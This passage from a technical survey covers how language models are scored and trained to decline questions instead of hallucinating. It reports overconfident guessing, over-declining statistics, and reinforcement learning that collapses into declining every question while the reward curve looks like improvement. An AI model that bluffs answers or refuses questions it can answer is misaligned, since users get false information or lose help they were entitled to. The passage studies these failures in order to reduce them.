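| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

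The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, by 13 points for Grok 4 and 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also lowers each model's error rate, which is the gap between the first two columns. The error rate falls from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that removes about two thirds of the errors in three of the four models. With an open rubric, the check raises the score of every model at every penalty.

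Part of this comes from the penalty alone, since at L = 1 the check also helps under the closed rubric, where the models aren't given the scoring rules. Stating the rubric also lets one system do well at every penalty, including L = 0, because the rubric indicates when to guess. The gain at L = 0 is small, though, and comes from picking between two answers rather than declining when they disagree.

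At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. Calculated from the rounded closed-rubric figures, the scores at L = 3 are about −0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.53 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.83 for GPT-5 and −0.92 for Grok 4. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro would reach about 0.34 and GPT-5 about zero, while the other two would stay negative. At L = 9, all four would be negative even with the check.

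These results don't rank the models, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings without tuning them or equalizing cost. Running Grok 4 cost about $950, compared with $154 for Claude Opus 4.5. The order also depends on the measure. Grok 4 ties with GPT-5 for second place on closed-rubric accuracy, comes last on the closed rubric with a penalty of L = 1, and is second again when the question states that penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy just by being told to guess, so its closed-rubric accuracy understated how often it could answer correctly.

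### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric is useful only if models act on it. The four frontier models did so to some extent. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all but one case, they declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. Other experiments have had worse results.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that wrong answers would be penalized, by up to 100 points. At the maximum penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. They tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard science questions and school mathematics. The models still answered almost every question, and telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

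Wang and colleagues then asked each model for its confidence and applied the L/(1 + L) rule themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, so declining every question, which scores zero, was still better. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. On this exam, however, the confidence figures were badly wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91% and differed from its success rate by 84 percentage points on average, an error too large for any threshold to help much.

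A model can also decline more often without responding to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training each. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share they declined by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should make models decline more.

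Moon also looked for decisions that make no sense under any fixed belief, such as declining a question at a 50% threshold but answering it at 90%. Without the added line, models made such decisions on up to 40% of their questions. Misjudging their chances of being right didn't fully explain the problem, because the models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

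Larger models can weigh the odds of a bet when that is their only task. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested models under rules where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models declined only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same odds were presented as a plain gamble, with no question to answer, they declined 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers suspect that models struggle to combine answering, estimating confidence and weighing the odds. Giving each of these steps its own call to the model helped a good deal when penalties were high.

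The wording may explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. Moon cites work by Zong and colleagues in which models responded much more to a reward for declining to answer than to a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues used the reward in their main experiment, while Wang and colleagues used penalties. But the wording probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Kalai and colleagues report similar results from a small trial with penalties, and the experiments also used different questions and models.

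### Objections to the proposal

People rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and that closed rubrics, which leave the penalty for errors out of the question, are therefore closer to real use. A closed test with suitable scores could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. But they argue that developers would never agree on those scores, because the right penalty depends on the problem, the product and the users. OpenAI argues that stating the penalty in the question makes grading objective, even if the number is arbitrary, and allows one model to be the best at all penalties. If the penalty is left out, a model that often declines to answer scores better when the penalty is high, and one that answers more readily scores better when it is low.

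That is a good defense of open rubrics as a test, but it doesn't settle what a model should do when nobody states a threshold, and the model will have one anyway. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, without any instruction, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. If its confidence figures are accurate, it acts as though a wrong answer loses about 0.6 points for every point a right answer gains. That may suit a quiz, but it would be reckless for questions about drug doses.

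Some wrong answers to the same question also do more harm than others. Overstating how many people an elevator can carry is worse than understating it, but a single L treats both errors alike. The proposal lets the tester pick a different L for each question but doesn't otherwise address this problem.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves no category for a hedged answer, a reply that omits a doubtful detail, or a question back to the user. OpenAI calls this scale a "false trichotomy" but defends it as better than the false choice between right and wrong. Stating probabilities would be more precise but can sound absurd, as in being "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) instead proposes scoring how a model distributes probability across the possible answers. It adapts 12 benchmarks to this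 method, and on half of them all six models tested scored below zero. The score captures more than the three categories do, but computing it requires access to the model's probabilities, and users see only the reply.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, rejecting the idea that a model guesses because scoring rewards it. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and declining, because producing text is all it can do, and that changing the rewards can't alter this. "I don't know" is also generated text, but GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions under one instruction and 1.5% under another. The stated scoring can therefore change whether a model answers or declines, and for someone building a product it makes little difference whether that counts as a choice.

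### Choosing a penalty for a product

A company that deploys a model knows more about its users than a benchmark designer does, so it can set L directly. L = H/B, where B is how much better off a user is with a right answer than with no answer, and H is how much worse off they are with a wrong answer than with no answer.

Suppose a medical product answers questions about drug doses. If it declines, the user spends ten minutes calling a pharmacist, so a right answer is worth ten minutes. If the company judges that a wrong dose is on average as bad as losing 500 minutes, then L = 500/10 = 50, and the model should answer only if it is more than 98% sure. These numbers are made up, and a clinician should judge how bad a wrong dose is. The threshold depends just as much on how long the user's alternative takes. If it is night and finding a pharmacist would take 100 minutes, L drops to 5 and the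 threshold to 83%. The same product can use a much lower L for questions about a clinic's opening hours.

In a trivia app, a wrong answer is a small annoyance, so L = 0.25 might be reasonable, which gives a threshold of 20%. L = 0 would be too low, because the app would then answer every question and make up answers to those that have none. The threshold determines only whether the model answers, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right should still come with a clear expression of doubt.

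Halving or doubling L, the guess about harm, puts the trivia threshold at 11% or 33% and the medical one at 96% or 99%. The medical threshold changes less, but telling 96% from 99% is hard. With 50 test answers, a model that is right 98% of the time makes about one error and a model that is right 95% of the time makes two or three, a difference that could easily be luck. With 300 answers, the expected numbers of errors are 6 and 15.

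Many models follow a stated threshold poorly, so the company should apply the threshold outside the model, to a confidence figure it has checked against questions like those its users ask. Moon shows why the questions matter. At a 50% threshold, applying it outside the model worked better than the "I abstain" instruction when Moon tuned the confidence figures on the test questions themselves. But when he tuned them on one trivia collection and used them on another, the outside threshold did worse than the instruction at a 75% threshold.

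Splitting the decision into three calls doesn't always help. On medical exam questions with L = 8, it raised the average score of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested from −0.57 to −0.16. At L = 0.25, it lowered the average from 0.77 to 0.74, because the models declined questions that were worth a guess. So the trivia app can mostly let its model answer. The medical product needs the separate confidence check, and its model should also be compared with declining every question, which still scored higher than the six-model average at L = 8. If the model can't beat that at L = 50, the product should send dose questions to a pharmacist.

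## Training a model to decline

A confidence check outside the model keeps some wrong answers from users but does not reduce how many the model makes up. Developers can also retrain the model. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on questions paired with the replies it should give.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

If every reply in the training data is a confident answer, the model is also trained to answer confidently when it has no knowledge of the subject. Adding replies that say "I don't know" helps only if they are paired with questions the model can't answer, and those differ from model to model.

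Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, found the right questions by testing the model first:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Each training example gives the correct answer, asks whether the model is sure, and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on both sets.

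Later papers mostly test a blunter variant, which replaces the answer to every uncertain question with "I don't know".

The researchers applied R-Tuning to models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the largest model scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Results on unfamiliar subjects were less consistent. On one set of factual questions, R-Tuning raised the largest model's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the mid-sized model's from 78.1 to 74.6.

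The sorting step is crude, because a question the model gets right half the time can end up in either set by chance. A second version has the model answer each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as uncertain. This version needs no answer key and generally worked better, but it assumes the model is uncertain about exactly half of the questions.

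### Labels that go stale

An "unsure" label describes the model before training, but training can change which questions the model is able to answer. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, so that it would learn few new facts, and then retested it on MMLU. The probability that the model gave to the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. Fine-tuning seems to make the model's existing knowledge easier to retrieve. If such a question is labeled "I don't know", the model learns to withhold an answer that it has just become able to give.

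They also found many pairs of questions that the model represented in nearly the same way but that had opposite labels. For example, if a model can correctly give one footballer's birthplace but not another's, training it to answer the first question and decline the second can teach it to decline both.

This kind of fine-tuning makes models decline too often. Zhu and colleagues report that it cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

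One way to reduce over-declining is to do a trial run before the real training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on questions it already answers well, then checks whether its answers to other questions improve. Questions that improved don't get an "I don't know" label. Among the rest, the label goes to those with the least consistent answers, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the resulting list. This reduced over-declining, but the labels are based on the trial run and don't update as the model changes during the real one.

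Wen and colleagues describe two other remedies from the literature. One is LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one study they cite, full fine-tuning made models decline too often and lose general skills, and LoRA reduced both problems. The other remedy is preference training, which uses pairs of replies to teach the model to favor answering the questions it can answer and declining the rest.

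### How ordinary reinforcement learning removes declining

Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels, because it scores whatever the model currently writes. But the standard reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, which teaches the model not to decline.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a correct reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. If one of eight replies is correct, four are wrong and three decline, the average is 0.125. The wrong replies and the declining ones are all 0.125 below it, so training discourages both equally. If none of the replies is correct, all eight score 0 and the question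 doesn't change the model. Training can therefore make declining less likely on questions that the model sometimes gets right, and it never makes declining more likely on the others.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement finetuning could reduce how often models declined unanswerable math problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data largely restored the models' tendency to decline them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a test on 20 datasets in which training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. That average covers only two pairs of models, but the drop also occurred in subjects on which developers had explicitly trained the reasoning models.

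### TruthRL's three-way reward

The obvious fix is to score declining above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This error penalty of 1 sets the answer threshold at 50%, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

In the example with eight replies, the average reward is now −0.375. Declining scores higher than that, so training encourages the model to decline. On an easier question with five correct replies, one wrong and two declining, the average is 0.5, so training discourages declining. The same three rewards can therefore encourage or discourage declining, depending on what the model can do at that moment, and there are no labels to become outdated.

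The researchers trained several models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with retrieved web pages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, with the web pages supplied. (What the paper calls the hallucination rate is the error rate here, the share of all questions answered wrongly.)

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
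| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward (1 or −1) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward (1, 0 or −1) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the two-way reward gave the most correct answers and almost never declined. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the two-way reward, but it also lowered the error rate by 20.1 points, which is more than five fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost. On a subset of questions so hard that almost no method got any right, the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly, while the one trained with the two-way reward made up an answer nearly every time.

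Errors fell similarly without the web pages, averaged over four question sets. Llama's error rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its accuracy from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen2.5 7B, errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%. The gains were smaller for larger models, which made fewer errors to begin with.

Wei and colleagues also asked the untrained model each question 256 times, marked the questions it never got right as unknown, and gave a reward of 1 for declining those. With the three-way reward, this made the model slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model's abilities changed. Outdated labels hurt fine-tuning in the same way. Preference training with one fixed set of pairs left 43.7% of answers wrong, about as many as no training. Refreshing the pairs three times reduced errors to 29.5%, but errors rose again after a fourth round.

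### Adjusting the reward for declining

A product may need a confidence threshold other than 50%. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining r, then answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5 gives a threshold of 25%, and setting it to 0.5 gives 75%.

TruthRL tests both r = 0 and r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, Llama declined 33.7% of the CRAG questions, answered 50.5% correctly and got 15.8% wrong. The paper concludes that r = 0 is best, but it judges by right answers minus wrong ones, which gives no credit for declining, just as r = 0 does. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, so that answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, r = 0.5 scores higher.

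In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r more widely. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
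| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Raising the reward made both models decline more often, but some settings were more useful than others. At r = 0, Qwen got about as many questions wrong as before training and nearly 10 points fewer right, so it did worse than the untrained model on the score it was trained to improve. At r = 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, up from 71%, which suggests that it had learned something about which ones to skip. These results come from about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

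Granite went from declining 7% of questions to declining 78% when the reward for declining rose by a quarter of a point, and at the next step it declined every question. A developer trying to make a model more cautious could easily make it decline too often to be useful.

### Why training can end in silence

A model that declines every question earns 0, even when it could earn more by answering the questions it is best at. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can still get stuck at declining everything.

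If answering every question loses points on average, training pushes the model toward declining in general, even on questions it can answer, because the same internal machinery handles all questions. If P is the probability that the model answers, the strength of any correction is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1%, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets hardly any signal to start again. The KL penalty, which developers usually add to keep the model close to its starting version and rely on to prevent this problem, weakens by the same factor.

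A developer may not notice that the model is declining too often. The average reward starts negative and climbs toward 0 as the model declines more questions, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training led the model to decline questions that it could still solve within ten steps. Tracking the share of questions answered, alongside the reward, would reveal the problem.

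The results for the medical exam questions fit this account. Granite gets 46.8% right when it has to answer everything, so answering everything gains points on average at thresholds of 25% and 37.5% and loses points at 50% and 65%. Granite kept answering at the two lower thresholds and declined all or nearly all questions at the two higher ones. Qwen gets 67.5% right, which is above all four thresholds, and it never began declining nearly everything. A model that would lose points on average doesn't always stop answering, though. Without web pages, Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 39% of the CRAG questions it attempted, yet TruthRL's training raised the share of questions it declined to only about 66%.

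The choice of grader also affects how often a model learns to decline. In TruthRL, when a simple rule replaced the language model that graded answers, Llama declined about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A strict rule can reject correct answers for their wording, so the model gets less reward for answering than it should. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, people reviewed some of the replies that exact matching had marked wrong and found 40 that were correct.

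GRPO can also change the effective penalty for wrong answers without the developer's knowledge, because it divides each reply's distance from the group's average reward by the spread of the group's rewards. If seven of eight replies decline and one is wrong, the wrong one scores about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, while a single right answer in its place would score about +2.6. Once answers become rare, any penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1. A developer who set a penalty of 4.5 so that the model would answer only when it was more than 82% likely to be right would instead be training it to answer at anything above 50%.

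### Keeping some attempts alive

One remedy is to adjust the reward for declining during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search the web. The less often an earlier version of the model got a question right, the higher the starting reward for declining that question. The method then lowers the reward when the model declines too often and raises it when it declines too rarely.

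Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change what the training maximizes. They set the reward at 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error. The usual objective is the average reward, which collapsed in their tests too: with c = 0.4, a model of 1.7 billion parameters ended up declining every training problem. Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes this instead:

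(1 − c) × ln(probability of success) + c × ln(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the objective drops sharply as success becomes rare, and the incentive to keep solving problems doesn't fade. The drawback is a softer threshold for declining. Suppose the model's answers to a question are right with probability q. If q is at least c, the objective is highest when the model always answers. If q is lower, the objective is highest when the model answers a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, that is 40% of the time, whereas under the ordinary rule the model would always decline. In practice, the model learns from a limited number of attempts at each question, and when all of them fail, only the second term has any effect, which favors declining.

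Arora and colleagues trained a single model for five values of c, adding a sentence to each problem to indicate how careful the model should be. On problems from the AIME, a hard American math competition, the most careful setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. The model solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems than it did at the setting that ignores fallbacks. It could have solved at most about 21% to begin with, so nearly all of the change came from declining problems it would have got wrong.

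The approach also works when falling back takes several steps. In a version of Minesweeper where the model could stop before clearing the board, a model with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model with no reward for playing safe won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The researchers suspect that caution kept the first model in winnable positions. They have not tested coding agents or other long tasks, where a safe fallback is harder to define.

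### Learning the phrase without the judgment

Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to decline if the model almost never does so before training, because it can reward only what the model sometimes does. Granite initially said "I don't know" to about 3 in 10,000 open-ended math problems, so it could rarely be rewarded for declining. After training, it declined none.

Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" before starting reinforcement learning. In one version, they attached the phrase to a random 30% of questions, and in another to the questions the model had got wrong. Both versions taught the model to decline, with rates of 39% and 44% at r = −0.5. They describe the random version as a success, since it halved the error rate.

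A better test of judgment is how often the model is right when it does answer. This share stays the same if the model declines at random and rises if it declines the questions it would get wrong. Before training, Granite was right on 46% of the math problems it attempted. After the random warm-up it was right on 57%, but the model trained without a warm-up was right on 66% and answered every problem. After the warm-up on its own errors, Granite declined 44% of problems and was right on only 39% of the rest, so it had not learned when to decline, though the warm-up may also have damaged its mathematics.

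Training can also make a model decline more often without making it follow a stated confidence threshold. Moon found the same weakness in small models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained Qwen3 14B in four ways, using prompts that stated how confident the model had to be to answer. Before training, the model answered 79% of trivia questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. After training, it answered 28% to 46% of the questions across the four versions, and 22% to 31% of its answers were wrong. But raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only about 2 percentage points, and the share fell just as much in a version whose reward ignored the threshold.

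Part of the reason may be how GRPO and similar methods compare replies. A higher threshold lowers the reward of every answer by the same amount. If all eight replies to a question are answers, the group's average falls by that amount too, so each reply's reward relative to the average doesn't change. The threshold affects training only when some replies in a group answer and others decline.

The clearest gain in that study came from training a second copy of the model to judge the answers of the first, which was left unchanged. This selector learned from 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Using it instead of a calibrated confidence score from the original model raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training three selectors took under two hours in total, while twelve runs of reinforcement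 learning took almost 24 hours, although the two kinds of training used different amounts of data.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another way to avoid silence is to remove the option to decline from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer applies the threshold afterwards. Che and colleagues recommend this because a model that must report its confidence on every question can't learn to stay silent.

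The reward has to make honesty pay. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It subtracts a Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

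p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating honest confidence always gives the highest average reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27, and stating 100% earns 0.20. An honest model earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

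Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average, while one that gives a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score that forecasters often use also rewards honesty, but its penalties have no upper limit. Under it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 scored by the absurd answer.

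Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that come with several paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Standard training with a reward of 1 or 0 left an average gap of 0.37 between the model's stated confidence and its success rate, while RLCR left a gap of 0.03. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% with standard training and 62.1% with RLCR. Asking the model with standard training to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced its gap to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

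Researchers have not settled whether applying a threshold to a model's stated confidence works better than training the model to decline. In the AIME and other math tests, GracefulRL solved more problems with fewer errors than RLCR with a threshold, but that comparison covers only two small models and one subject. With a confidence figure, a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model. This approach doesn't fit tasks such as Minesweeper, where the model has to decide at every move whether to go on. Researchers are still developing the reward, and *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR by adding a measure of confidence in the model's reasoning.

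### Confidence that matches the model's own uncertainty

RLCR compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the model's own consistency. If a model gives the same date in nine out of ten attempts, it should sound about 90% sure. The paper calls this faithful calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time can state 70% confidence in every answer, matching its overall success rate, and still fail this test.

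In this method, the model attaches a confidence figure to each sentence, and the reward depends on how well these figures match the model's consistency across repeated answers. The model also predicts how close the match will be. Replies whose figures match better than average get extra weight, and a more accurate prediction increases that weight. This is the "metacognitive feedback" of the title. The idea is that a model that can judge its own performance is better able to improve it.

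Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. A second language model then turns the figures into ordinary phrases of doubt, so a developer can change the style without retraining.

Like semantic entropy, faithful confidence can't expose a myth that the model repeats consistently, though the reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration. Someone building a medical product should care more about whether the model's confidence matches the facts, since a faithful report of a false belief does little to help a patient.

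### New subjects and lost accuracy

R-Tuning called declining a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. The evidence since then is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a study that found this kind of fine-tuning carried over poorly to new subjects and models. In one of TruthRL's tests, Llama solved 83.0% of grade-school math problems before it was fine-tuned on factual questions with "I don't know" labels. Afterward, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

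Confidence training only partly carries over to subjects outside the training data. On those subjects, RLCR's confidence differed from its success rate by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 after standard training. An average error of 21 points is still too large for a product that has to distinguish 96% from 99%. The trained selector had a similar problem on a second set of factual questions, where it beat the original confidence score but still did worse than declining every question.

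In GracefulRL, a model trained only on math handled unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography better at its careful settings. It scored 0.677 on a scale that combines catching unanswerable questions with not declining answerable ones, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. Training on several subjects should help further.

Improving calibration can also reduce accuracy. In RLCR's math training, a short warm-up with 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty reduced the gap on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, probably because the model forgot some of what it knew. Skipping the warm-up was better in that case. If a model never declines on its own and needs some warm-up, Jha and colleagues suggest attaching "I don't know" to only 10% to 20% of the examples in the random version.

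### What developers disclose

All these experiments used open models, and the researchers published the rewards they chose. But outsiders mostly see only the results of training commercial chatbots. In OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more often than o4-mini, but the figures don't show what reward, grader or training questions produced the change. It could come from a three-way reward, confidence training or an unpublished method.

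Developers also report hallucinations in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini among the evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. The net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 works like TruthRL's reward, but a company may not train with the score it reports. Similarly, most of the researchers behind TruthRL work at Meta, but their paper covers experiments, and Meta may train its products differently.

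Anyone choosing a model for a product would learn most from four facts about its training. The first two are how much reward the model got for declining compared with right and wrong answers, and whether its responses were graded by a fixed rule, a language model or user ratings. The other two are how many of the training questions had no answer, and how often the model declined questions it could answer, both before and after training.

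## Measuring declining against hallucination

Outsiders can test whether a model declines at the right times even if its developer discloses nothing about the training. They need some questions that the model should answer and some that it should decline. A made-up test with 100 questions of each kind might turn out like this:

| | Answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Question has an answer | 85 (70 right, 15 wrong) | 15 |
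| Question has no answer | 30 | 70 |

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, which is 70% here. Precision is the share of declined questions that really were unanswerable, 70 out of 85 or 82%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That comes to 76%. The abstention rate, the share of all questions that the model declined, is 42.5%. The over-declining rate, the share of answerable questions that it declined, is 15%.

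Precision and F1 depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the test had only 10 unanswerable questions instead of 100, and the model declined questions of each type at the same rates as before. It would decline 7 of the unanswerable questions and 15 of the answerable ones, so its precision would drop from 82% to 32%. Recall and the over-declining rate would stay the same, which makes them safer for comparing results from different tests. Testers should report both, because a program that declines everything has a recall of 100%. Its F1 on the balanced test would be 67%, only 9 points below the model's.

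A model is not over-declining when it declines a question it can't answer correctly, even if an answer exists. To check whether it could have answered correctly, a tester can ask it the declined questions again and tell it to guess, much as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA.

Models that are good at declining may also decline too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models on answering from supplied documents, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined every task with contradictory evidence. But its over-declining rate was 25.9%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

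### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how much knowledge a model has and how it responds when it lacks the answer. All of the test's questions are answerable.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A language-model agent wrote the questions from recent, authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or removed the faulty ones. It made a vague question about contract law specific by adding the court and the year of the case. It dropped a question about when someone last edited the Python 3.13 documentation, because that tests knowledge of the source rather than of Python.

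The agent also tried the questions on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough. Only an expert in the field was meant to know the answers, so the scores don't show how often chatbots are wrong about everyday matters.

The model gets no documents or tools. The prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident and states that declining is better than a wrong answer. This is a loose kind of open rubric, since the prompt indicates that wrong answers are penalized but not by how much.

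Another language model then sorts the replies into four groups. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, that counts as declining.

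With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a declined answers, the three measures are:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and uses an error penalty of 1, which means an answer threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

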